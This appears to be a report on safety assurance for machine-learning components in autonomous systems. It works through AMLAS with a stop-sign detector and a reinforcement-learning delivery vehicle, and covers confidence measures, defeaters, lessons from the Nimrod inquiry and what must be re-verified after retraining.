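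In the stage 2 pattern, all this belongs with the claim that the model requirements are a valid development of the safety requirements. Domain experts can support that claim by reviewing the documents. Another way to support it is to simulate a system that only just meets the model requirements and observe whether it behaves safely. For the stop signs, the simulation would need to include detectors like A, B and C.

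### Stage 3: what the data must contain

MLR2 applies to the following conditions, which the team chooses with domain experts.

| Feature | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

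There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The team has to turn these conditions and the other model requirements into data requirements. AMLAS groups the data requirements under the four properties in the lifecycle survey by Ashmore and colleagues: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

For *relevance*, the example requires pictures representative of those from the car's own camera, and only signs found on UK roads. The team has pictures taken in Germany with a different camera. It argues that the two cameras perform comparably and produce images of the same resolution, and it checks the pictures for signs not found on UK roads and removes them.

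The *completeness* requirement calls for samples of "each viable combination" of the features in the table. The team has some discretion over which combinations are viable. If it decides that the sun cannot cause glare in the dark, 432 combinations drop out and 1,296 remain. One picture of each would satisfy the requirement as worded but would reveal little about performance. To be 95% confident that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in a single combination, a tester needs it to find the sign in all of 59 independent pictures. Testing 1,296 combinations this way takes about 76,000 pictures. The team in the example finds too few pictures with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

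Hawkins and colleagues give a similar count for a system that recognises 43 types of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. They accept that most teams cannot cover them all. The team should find the gaps, such as a 40 mph sign half hidden in light rain early in the morning, and explain why they don't matter for safety.

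*Accuracy* depends largely on the people who draw the boxes. Each box must contain the whole stop sign, including any part hidden behind something else. The team trains the labellers and checks a random sample of their boxes. Labelling can greatly affect how well a model performs. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote.

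In the example, *balance* means equal numbers of pictures of every sign in the Highway Code. The team has too few pictures of some wildlife warnings, so it merges them into one class, and it discards surplus pictures of speed limits. This balances the classes but not the individual signs, so the team should record the difference and explain why it is harmless. Data with balanced classes can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting kidney failure whose training patients were 93.6% male.

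The team explains in a report why these requirements are sufficient, and records in a data generation log how it collected, processed and augmented the samples. It then argues that the development, internal test and verification data all meet the requirements. Paterson and colleagues later say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because they should contain many difficult cases. A team would therefore have to write separate requirements for the verification data, or its argument would contradict itself.

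### Stage 4: choosing and training the model

The developers select a type of model and record why. For the sign detector they choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because others have used it successfully in driving. To save time and cost, they start from a model trained for an autonomous truck, whose camera they believe captured similar features. This belief is a weaker justification than those they give for the data, and a reviewer might ask whether it holds for a camera mounted at a different height.

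The developers also apply image mix-up, which blends pairs of training pictures, and vary the learning rate during training. For these techniques, the log must record why the developers used them and what improvement they observed. If they use a new combination of techniques, they must show that the techniques still work together.

Training produces many candidate models, and several may satisfy SR1 and SR2 on the internal test data. Suppose one misses the sign in 4% of frames and gives false detections in 0.3%, a second has rates of 2% and 0.8%, and a third has 4.5% and 0.6%. The developers can discard the third, which is worse than the first on both measures. To choose between the other two, they must decide whether a missed frame or a false detection puts the car at greater risk. Hawkins and colleagues add that the answer can differ between settings, such as town and country roads.

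The main claim for the stage is that the development of the model is sufficient. The team supports this partly with internal test results, and has to justify why these indicate that the model meets its requirements. Almost all the remaining support comes from the development log, which is evidence for claims about the type of model, its parameters and the process. If the log doesn't give reasons, those three claims have very little support.

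### Stage 5: testing the model and finding its limits

The verification team must carry out at least one activity for every model requirement, and must work independently of the developers. Hawkins and colleagues want more independence for more critical models, so in some cases a different organisation might do the verification. In the log, the team explains each test and how it kept the verification data from the developers.

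For the sign detector, the team adds pictures of the extreme conditions in the table and of combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where it can't find real pictures, it alters existing ones. Fog is a particular problem for the camera in the example, and the team wants to show that the detector performs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver.

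The team uses a tool called DeepCert, which adds artificial fog to an image at an adjustable strength, ε. The team tests the model at increasing strengths to find where it stops meeting its requirement. For some networks, DeepCert can also prove that no fog weaker than a certain ε will change the classification of any image in the verification set. In a plot that Paterson and colleagues label as illustrative, the mean average precision falls below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. They say that if the fog expected in normal operation is weaker than that, the team may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement.

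The team cannot make that argument until it knows what thickness of real fog corresponds to an ε of 0.5. The table of conditions has only "low", "medium" and "high", so someone must measure where "high" falls on the ε scale. The comparison with a competent driver would also need data on human drivers. Any proof would cover only the images in the verification set, not other pictures of the same junction. It would also cover only the sign's class, so the position of the box needs a different method.

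Hawkins and colleagues are wary of proofs about very small changes to a network's input. They write that knowing a network tolerates changes of less than 0.06 in each pixel value tells a user little about how it will behave in rain. Paterson and colleagues add that proof methods like these cannot yet handle the large networks used in many industrial applications. AMLAS lets the team use tests, proofs or both, and requires a reason for the combination. If the team uses a proof, it must also justify why the mathematical property captures the intent of the original requirement.

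A reviewer can now trace the fog result up to MLR2, then to MLR1 and SR1, and then to the hazard of driving through a junction. The weakest link is probably between MLR1 and the safety requirements. Better evidence about fog would not fix it, because the test measures the same average precision.

### Stage 6: putting the model in the car

In the 2025 version of AMLAS, the development team lists the camera, computer and software libraries it assumed, along with the inputs it expects the model to receive in use, and checks them against the real equipment. It then writes a plan for testing the model inside the system, including the expected results and why the tests are sufficient. The argument for this stage also covers monitoring after release.

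The computer in the example is the one the team had expected, but it needs a lighter version of the software library used in training. To run on this computer, the model has to store its weights (the numbers it learned) at lower precision, which may make it less accurate. Paterson and colleagues give no figure for any loss of accuracy. They require the team to repeat the verification on the car's hardware and show that the lower-precision model still satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3.

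Going back to those three requirements matters. Suppose compression lowers the mean average precision from 0.93 to 0.91 and the share of frames with a correct detection from 96% to 94%. The model would still meet MLR1 but would violate SR1. Any proof about fog would apply only to the original weights, so the team would have to repeat it for the compressed ones.

Hawkins and colleagues organised this stage differently in 2021, putting more emphasis on what happens when the model is wrong. The development team predicts the model's likely errors, records them in an erroneous behaviour log, and designs the rest of the system to tolerate them. For example, if the model briefly fails to detect a pedestrian it detected a moment earlier, the car can assume the pedestrian is still there, because people do not suddenly disappear. The team then tests the whole system in realistic scenarios, such as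 changing lanes on a motorway, and must justify its choice of scenarios.

### Learning by trial and reward

The sign detector learns from labelled pictures. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent instead learns by trial and error, gradually changing its behaviour to increase the numerical reward it receives for its actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS for such systems and names the result AMLAS-RL.

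The largest change is in stage 3. The team has no fixed data set to inspect, because the agent generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator. What it sees next depends on its actions, which change as it learns. The team therefore writes three plans in place of the three data sets. The training plan specifies the simulator, how each attempt starts and ends, and what the team will record. The internal test plan sets out how the developers will judge the result. An independent team writes the verification plan to find out when the agent fails, and the developers do not see this plan.

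The four data properties still apply, mostly to the simulator. Its physics must be accurate, it must cover the operating environment, and its sensor readings must resemble those of the real machine. The training plan must provide balance by making the agent explore widely and revisit situations where it needs more practice.

Requirements also change. It is hard to say whether a single action, such as a left turn, is safe, so the team has to judge whole sequences of actions. If the agent controls the entire vehicle, the vehicle's requirements can apply directly to the agent, so the difficulty with mean average precision does not arise.

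Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random positions. Its inputs were 48 range readings, and its outputs were the speeds of the two wheels. It started with 250 units of energy and used one at every time step. The safety requirements were to reach the goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

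The agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal, with a small penalty for entering an unsafe zone and a large one for a collision. The developers planned 500 training attempts, then ran 1,000 test missions. The verification team ran 500 missions of the same kind and 250 that began close to the obstacle. It also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle, using probabilities estimated from 5,000 further missions, and calculated the results with model-checking software.

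| Measure | Limit | Developers' tests | Random verification tests | Starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 in any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests, the random verification tests and the model check, but failed two requirements in targeted tests that started it near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues did not deploy the vehicle and concluded that the team should return to stage 3 and reconsider all three plans. The verification team would have approved the vehicle without the targeted tests.

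The passes were narrow, however. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score 60.2% or higher in about a quarter of such 1,000-mission tests. Similarly, 57.6% in 250 missions is weak evidence that the true success rate near the obstacle is below 60%. The vehicle certainly broke the requirement on unsafe zones there, since an average of 23.5 steps means that at least some missions exceeded 20. But an average of 15.9 doesn't show that it met the requirement elsewhere, since it could have spent no steps in the zones in half the missions and 32 in the other half. The developers should have counted the missions that exceeded 20 steps.

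Model checking adds less evidence than its separate column might suggest, because its probabilities came from running the same vehicle in the simulator. The paper's printed formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported figures fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably only in the text. AMLAS requires a justification that the formal property matches the requirement, and a reviewer who asked for it would probably catch the mistake.

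### Limits of the method

AMLAS was designed for supervised learning before release, mainly for perception and prediction tasks. Paterson and colleagues exclude generative systems such as large language models, and say that reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning and several newer kinds of model need further work. AMLAS-RL begins to adapt the method to reinforcement learning. It has only one simulated example so far, but a repeat of the task with a physical robot is planned.

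The method also depends on a correct hazard analysis for the whole system. If the safety engineers had not considered false detections, there would be no SR2, and the team could complete every later stage without noticing the omission. Stage 2 offers some protection, because Hawkins and colleagues require the team to analyse the model's outputs for new kinds of failure and report them to the system's engineers. Paterson and colleagues still advise using AMLAS together with standards and guidance for the wider system.

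They list three open questions: how to define precise metrics for model requirements, how to justify the four data properties from a safety point of view, and how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence remain valid in use. Picardi and colleagues, several of whom went on to develop AMLAS, had already called the generation of requirements an open challenge in 2020. The stop-sign example suggests that this is still the hardest part, since it uses a common benchmark score and leaves the difficult justification to the developer.

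*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and for having few tools to manage evidence or generate the safety case. York does offer a 2022 prototype for the drawing program Microsoft Visio. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the prototype guides users through the activities and assembles the safety case as they add artefacts. Teams have applied the method in medicine, cars and satellites, but in 2025 Paterson and colleagues were still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case.

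## How strongly evidence supports a claim, and how reviewers challenge it

In the AMLAS stop-sign example, the links from the fog test up to the hazard would be the same whether the team had tested ten foggy pictures or ten thousand. A trace shows which claim a result bears on, but somebody still has to judge whether the result is strong enough. Engineers disagree about how to express that judgement, particularly whether to use a number. Reviewers also have to look for reasons a claim might be false.

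### How a learned component causes harm

To judge whether a test is relevant, a reviewer needs some idea of how the component could fail. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a chain of causes that starts with a limitation in the training data or the model's design, such as too few pictures of stop signs in fog. This leaves the model with a weakness, which Burton calls an insufficiency. It may go unnoticed until the model receives an input that exposes it, called a triggering condition, such as a half-hidden sign on a foggy morning. The model then gives a wrong output, which becomes a safety failure only if later checks, such as a comparison with a map, fail to compensate for it.

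Burton sorts evidence into four categories by which part of this chain it concerns. The examples and weaknesses in the table apply his categories to the sign detector.

| Category | Example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | The share of signs that the detector and its later checks miss in a representative test | Testers cannot sample every condition |
| Evaluation of the model's insufficiencies | A blur test, or a study of whether misses cluster in successive frames | The property may have little to do with failures on the road |
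| Operation-time measures | A map check, with the share of missed signs that it catches | Some kinds of error have no effective check |
| Design-time measures | Adding foggy pictures to the training data, or keeping the car off certain roads | The team needs further tests to confirm the benefit |

Even direct measurement involves an assumption, because to estimate the failure rate on the road, testers have to weight each kind of input by how often the car will meet it. Burton points out that nobody can know these frequencies exactly for something as complex as automated driving. A simple count instead treats every test image as equally likely. Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in fog. If 2% of the test images show fog, its measured miss rate is 1.4%. In a region where 20% of signs appear in fog, the same detector would miss 4.8% of them overall.

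Evidence in one category can make up for weakness in another. If a model misses 1% of signs and a map check catches 90% of those, the car will be unaware of only 0.1% of signs. Burton wants the team to argue this separately for each kind of error, since a check that works for one may be useless for another. In his pedestrian detector example, later processing can filter out many false detections, but missed pedestrians are harder to notice, so developers might train the model to miss fewer people even if it raises more false alarms.

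However much evidence the team collects, it still has to infer the whole system's performance from measurements of particular properties. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible. There is no agreement on how to achieve this, which he blames partly on a split between two research communities. Safety researchers had published argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence, while machine-learning researchers had improved individual metrics without making clear whether the results together would be enough for acceptable safety.

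### Where the uncertainty lies

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the same Fraunhofer institute in Munich as Burton's paper, examines the weak points in such an inference. An author can use assurance claim points to mark assertions about context, evidence and reasoning. The paper considers how much anyone could know about each kind of assertion, using a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. In order, the levels concern randomness in the world, statistical confidence, the completeness of the evidence, and knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work at all.

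The blur test shows why the levels matter. The classifier recognised the signs in all 140 photographs with real blur. Statistics can show how far luck might explain that result, but not that the photographs include every important kind of blur or that the team knows which image features cause the network to make mistakes. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would reduce only the uncertainty due to luck.

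The paper's example is a pedestrian detector with an extra check that warns when an image is unlike the training data. To justify the context, the developers must define what counts as unlike, which is difficult when nobody can fully define a pedestrian. There is little evidence because very unusual images are rare. The reasoning is also doubtful, since the developers may not know how many of the detector's errors come from unusual images. One suggested remedy is to change the requirement so that the vehicle must detect every obstacle, human or not, which removes the need to define a pedestrian. Where the developers cannot reduce the uncertainty enough, the paper recommends restricting the conditions in which the system operates.

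Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) return to these gaps in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They propose extending conventional safety assurance and combining the extensions in one framework, but conclude only that this "may go some way" towards closing the gap with conventional systems.

### Putting a number on one piece of evidence

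Many safety cases express confidence only in words, arguing that the evidence is "sufficient" and that the remaining doubts are acceptable. Such wording can be misunderstood. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of American officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion, who understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

The obvious alternative is to state a probability that the claim is true, given the evidence. But the probability may be high only because the assessor already believed the claim. To find out what the evidence itself contributed, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures. One of these, from the statistician I. J. Good and his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing, is

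log₁₀ [ P(*E* | *C*) ÷ P(*E* | not *C*) ]

where P(*E* | *C*) is the probability of getting evidence *E* if claim *C* is true, and P(*E* | not *C*) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A result of zero means that the evidence does not help to decide the matter.

The claim is that the classifier misses at most one blurred sign in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the chance of no misses in the 140 photographs discussed earlier is 0.999¹⁴⁰, or about 0.87. If the claim is false, the chance depends on the classifier's actual miss rate.

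| True miss rate if the claim is false | Chance of no misses in 140 | Ratio | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.24 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| 50 in 1,000 | 0.0008 | about 1,140 | 3.06 |

The photographs practically rule out a terrible classifier, but they hardly distinguish an acceptable one from one that misses twice as many signs as the claim allows. So the strength of the evidence depends on which alternative the claim is compared with.

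The ratio also shows how far an assessor should change their mind. If the alternative is 10 misses in 1,000, the photographs raise one assessor's confidence from 50% to 78% and another's from 90% to 97%. The second assessor ends at a higher figure only because they started at one, since both used the same photographs.

Strong prior confidence can be legitimate if other evidence justifies it, and it is essential for very low failure rates. If testers run a system for *n* hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about 50%. Aviation allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and testing alone would take some 115,000 years to support that rate. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if testers already have good reason to be 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, they can expect about 10*n* further hours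 without a critical failure.

Measures of how strongly evidence supports a claim can disagree. John Maynard Keynes proposed log [ P(*C* | *E*) ÷ P(*C*) ], which compares confidence in the claim after and before seeing the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts could choose words from a scale on which "neutral" stands for 0.5, "confident" for 0.9 and "very confident" for 0.99. Going from neutral to confident gives a Keynes measure of 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm", but the highest possible value from a neutral start is 0.30, and Good's measure for the same change is 0.95. Going from confident to very confident gives 0.04 on Keynes's measure and 1.04 on Good's, so the two measures rank the changes in opposite orders. Bloomfield and Rushby know that this can happen, but they expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, and they see value in asking assessors several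 questions.

The mathematics also supports the familiar advice to vary the evidence. Once a classifier has passed thousands of tests with artificial blur, we would expect it to pass a thousand more, so those tests add little. A second piece of evidence adds most when it is unlikely given the first piece alone but likely if the claim is true. If the claim is that the classifier can handle blur, correct results on photographs taken from a car on a rough road would probably add more support than further tests with artificial blur.

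### Confidence in a whole argument

To get a figure for the main claim, an assessor has to combine the figures for the claims below it. Bloomfield and Rushby originally multiplied them. With multiplication, ten sub-claims at 95% give only about 60%, and deleting a branch of the argument raises the result. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this method for general use.

Their 2025 method calculates confidence in a claim differently depending on why the claim has several sub-claims. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the testing and the analysis fail independently, the assessor multiplies the doubts (5% × 10% = 0.5%) and gets 99.5% confidence. If the sub-claims instead cover separate hazards, the assessor averages the confidence in each sub-claim, weighted by its hazard's share of the risk.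 For three hazards with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, the overall confidence is 90.5%.

The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the side-claim, which in the example of unreachable code is that the two methods are independent enough. If that confidence is 90%, the total falls from 99.5% to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. This is odd, since a favourable second analysis can hardly make the claim less likely. The formula treats all the support as lost if the methods overlap, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby's own lower limit for overlapping evidence would still give 95%.

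The NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had already questioned such calculations. They altered the examples published with 12 methods until the results became implausible. In one, confidence that a list of hazards was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet confidence that the system was safe dropped only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another, an assessor averages the confidence in two sub-claims, 95% and 50%, and gets 72.5%. Dividing the stronger sub-claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

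Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor should calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument sound. A reviewer would reject an argument whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete, and their formula would give it only 0.009% confidence anyway. They call the example of the divided sub-claim contrived, because ten small test campaigns each deserve less confidence than the large campaign they were split from. That is reasonable, but the assessor must lower the figures, and the formula does not check whether this has been done.

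The inputs are still opinions. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously concerned about the seals in cold weather. They also report that practitioners in one study doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". In their earlier paper, they warned that the absolute values mean little and that the figures are for comparing arguments, or parts of one argument. A team can use such comparisons to see where more testing would help most, but a regulator should not treat 89.5% as a measured property of the system.

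### Recording doubts and answering them

A reviewer who doubts part of an argument can record the doubt as a defeater and attach it to the claim, step or evidence concerned. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of the detector missing clean, unobstructed signs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, though the claim may still be true. One example is discovering that the developers had seen the verification data.

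In Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as "unsupported" as soon as someone attaches a defeater to it. The table shows what could happen to an invented defeater for the blur test, "The developers trained the classifier with the same blur program."

| Status | Finding | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigated | Nobody has checked the development log | Treats the claim as unsupported |
| Refuted | The developers used no artificial blur | Restores the claim and keeps the defeater as a comment |
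| Sustained | The developers used the program throughout training | Repeats the test with a different program, or changes the claim |
| Accepted as a residual doubt | The developers used it on 12 of 200,000 images | Keeps the claim and records why the doubt is negligible |

A sustained defeater leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't disprove it, because the classifier might cope well with blur even though the test was flawed. Similarly, if a sub-claim proves false, the main claim is unsupported, but concluding that it must also be false would commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

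The team can answer a defeater with evidence or with a second defeater aimed at the first, and a reviewer can then challenge the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this exchange to the ancient Greek dialectical method. The exchange ends when the team is confident that no credible new information would change the decision. In a related approach, eliminative argumentation, the team starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it.

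Reviewers also look for common errors of reasoning. One is to argue from particular cases to a general rule, for example from good results on three test routes to all British roads. Another is to use evidence that supports only part of a claim. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, but not more likely to be red. Similarly, good results in fog do not support the snow half of "works in fog and snow". A third error is to use evidence about the wrong things. A white shoe is consistent with the claim that all ravens are black but should not count as support for it, and ten thousand pictures without stop signs cannot show that a detector finds stop signs.

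### Defeaters in the Adelard templates

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) tried the approach on learned components in Adelard's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, written for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates are partly completed arguments that a team can adapt to a system such as a driverless vehicle carrying equipment. In summer 2020, they held two workshops where experts, including some from the Ministry of Defence, the United States and Germany, looked for defeaters. The final report lists 18 defeaters for the template on requirements and 18 for the template on learned sensors, with possible responses.

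One worked example concerns the claim that the requirements are well-defined, which includes being able to trace them to the finished system. The defeater is that this traceability is unclear for a learned component. Engineers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but generally not to the part of a neural network that fulfils it. They can show that the network handles particular examples without showing that it handles every case the requirement covers. The suggested responses are to run more tests linked to the requirement and to rewrite it to state more precisely what the component can and cannot detect.

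They acknowledge that these measures may reduce the effect of the defeater without removing it. Extra tests are still individual examples, which was the original complaint. Rewriting the requirement is a better answer because it changes what the developer promises, although the resulting system may be less useful. Some other entries are further from a solution. The only response listed for the difficulty of comparing and combining machine-learning performance metrics is "Further research", so a team using the template would have to treat that doubt as open.

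The list of defeaters depends on who compiled it. In the requirements example, the authors note that someone who doubts the review panel's expertise may also doubt its list, and they warn against responding with many layers of argument. Every defeater for the requirements template fell within the overall case, which the authors took as some assurance about its structure. This is fairly weak support, because some of the participants came from Adelard and nobody had yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle.

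### What reviewers have missed

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and that careful work would have revealed the fire risk. It left many hazards open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The independent adviser had endorsed the work without reading the reports.

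The assumption that the Nimrod was safe is a clear example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this bias because their authors set out to show that a system is safe. Habli and colleagues find this criticism credible, but reject the related charge that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Using defeaters should help, since it requires people to write down reasons for doubt. With the Nimrod, though, it would have helped only if somebody had read the reports and been willing to object.

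Assessors normally review the argument rather than repeat the developers' work. Bloomfield and Rushby add that assessors may commission independent analyses. To do this well, they need skills comparable to the developers', and Habli and colleagues list an imbalance in skills between the two groups among the known problems with safety cases.

In a paper subtitled "An Impending Crisis?", Habli and colleagues warn that the field "risks a crisis of legitimacy" without trustworthy evidence that safety cases work and are worth the cost. They are particularly concerned that researchers keep producing new methods and tools while knowing little about how engineers write and use safety cases. The warning applies to several of the methods above. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the systematic use of defeaters is new and that engineers still need to work out how best to find and manage them.

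### Can assessors be consistent?

Alan Wassyng and colleagues objected in 2010 that regulators will struggle to assess safety cases consistently if every developer can argue differently. Two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system, or one could accept a weak argument because it was well presented. They favoured detailed standards for each domain, with inspection like that used in civil engineering.

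The usual response is to use shared patterns. Teams using AMLAS all fill in the same GSN diagrams, so an assessor knows where to find the reasons behind a data set. The five kinds of step and the reusable theories in Assurance 2.0 serve a similar purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby believe these will reduce the "bewilderment of choice" and make safety cases more predictable.

Patterns make arguments easier to compare, but two teams can fill in the same pattern with very different evidence and both call it sufficient. An assessor still needs an agreed idea of how much evidence is enough, which hardly exists yet for learned components. It is also unclear how widely engineers share patterns. Habli and colleagues found very little reported reuse, especially between organisations, and attribute this mainly to how few people publish their experience.

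## What must be redone when the model changes during development

Two assessors' agreement that the evidence for a stop-sign detector is sufficient covers only the version they assessed. A team may produce dozens of versions before release and can't practically repeat every activity for each one, so it needs to work out which evidence still holds after a change. Engineers call this change-impact analysis.

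The automotive standards ISO 26262 and UL 4600 both call for updating the safety case when the system changes. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of published methods by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reports that they divide the work into two phases, analysing the impact of the change and then updating the safety case. Neither standard gives concrete techniques, and engineers in industry still do the work by hand. According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014), developers decide whether the evidence still supports the claims, check that the argument reflects any new requirements, and review its logic.

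### Following a change through the argument

For a learned component, the analysis has five steps:

1. Identify what changed, by comparing the versions of the model, data, settings, software, requirements and operating domain.
2. Follow the traces from each changed item to the evidence that depends on it, and from there to the claims.
3. Mark each claim as untouched, in need of a recheck, or void. A void claim has lost its evidence, though it may still be true.
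4. Carry out the rechecks and produce new evidence for the void claims.
5. Record who made each decision and why, including the reason for leaving a claim untouched.

The first two steps depend on good records. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving specifications version numbers too, since they change along with the model and its data. To follow the traces, the team also needs a map of what depends on what. *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims* (Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues, 2020) maps the whole development process, showing its documents, the flow of information between them and the places where errors could enter.

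A change affects some claims directly and others through a ripple effect. If the manufacturer fits a new camera, the claim that the camera produces at most 12 pixels of blur is directly affected. The claim about detecting blurred signs depends on it, and so does every claim above that, up to the top of the safety case. The team can stop the ripple by rechecking the lowest claim. If the new camera also produces at most 12 pixels of blur, the claims above keep that part of their support, and the team need not mark them as void just because they trace back to the camera.

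The table shows where a team might start for six common changes.

| Change | Void | Recheck | Usually stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, from retraining on the same data | All test results and proofs for the old weights | Other components that correct the detector's mistakes | Hazard analysis, requirements, data checks, speed tests |
| Added data | Counts of pictures in each condition; all results for the old weights, once the team retrains | Labels on the new pictures; overlap with the verification data | Labelling procedure, hazard analysis |
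| New architecture | All results for the old model, including speed and memory tests; reasons for choosing it | Training techniques; whether the proof tool can handle the new network | Data sets, hazard analysis |
| Wider operating domain | Claims that the data and tests cover the domain | Hazard analysis, safety requirements, list of conditions | Results for the old conditions, if the model is the same |
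| New software library | Test results from the car's computer | Whether both libraries give the same outputs; proofs that assume exact arithmetic | Data, requirements, development log |
| Revised requirement | The conclusion that the model meets it; the old validation | Whether the test data suit the new wording | Raw test results |

A revised requirement can reverse the conclusion drawn from a measurement without making the measurement invalid. Suppose the detector found signs in 96% of frames and the safety engineers raise the required minimum from 95% to 97%. The detector now fails, and the team can conclude this without running the test again.

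When a model moves to a newer version of a software library, Paterson and colleagues ask for enough verification to show that the new version is backwards compatible. The team could run the model with both versions on every verification image. If the outputs are identical, the team can justify keeping the old results. If the confidence scores differ even slightly, some detections may drop below the threshold, so the team should repeat the tests.

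A well-designed safety argument can limit how much must be redone when the model changes. *The missing link* (2021) presents a safety-case template for driving systems in which the choice of claims depends on the perception task, not the particular model. After retraining, the team recalculates the limits on each pattern of errors, and software can update the limits higher up in the argument. The team still has to run the tests, but it doesn't have to redesign the argument.

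### Retraining the detector for fog

Suppose the verification team tests version 5.0 of the detector on 2,000 foggy pictures of different stop signs. The detector finds 1,820 of them, or 91%, which is below the required 95%. The developers add 8,000 foggy pictures to the training data and retrain the model as version 5.1. This invented table shows how they might mark the main claims.

| Claim | Mark | Reason |
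|---|---|---|
| A missed stop sign could send the car into a junction at speed | Untouched | The car and its roads are the same |
| The labelling procedure gives accurate boxes for partly hidden signs | Untouched | The rules and the labellers' training are the same |
| The labels in the training data are accurate | Recheck | Nobody has checked the new pictures, and fog hides the edges of signs |
| The training data are balanced | Recheck | Foggy pictures now make up a larger share |
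| This type of model suits the task | Recheck | The failure may have come from the model type rather than a lack of data |
| The detector finds at least 95% of signs in clear weather, rain and glare | Void | The results are for version 5.0 |
| Light fog never changes the classification of a verification image | Void | The proof used the old weights |
| The map check catches 90% of missed signs | Recheck | Version 5.1 may miss different signs |
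| The detector processes 30 frames a second | Untouched | The network's structure and the computer are the same |

The team can keep the hazard analysis because it concerns what happens when the car misses a sign, whatever the cause. They would have to revise it if the fog tests had revealed a new kind of failure, such as mistaking red brake lights for stop signs. They can also keep the labelling procedure, but they need new evidence that the labellers followed it for the fog data.

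The clear-weather results are void, even though the developers didn't intend to change how the detector behaves in clear weather, because retraining can adjust every weight in the network. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, point out that engineers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model. A network can also lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so developers normally retrain on a mixture of old and new data. Version 5.1 might find 96% of signs in fog while its score in heavy rain falls from 95.6% to 93.8%, and a team that repeated only the fog test would miss the drop and approve the new version.

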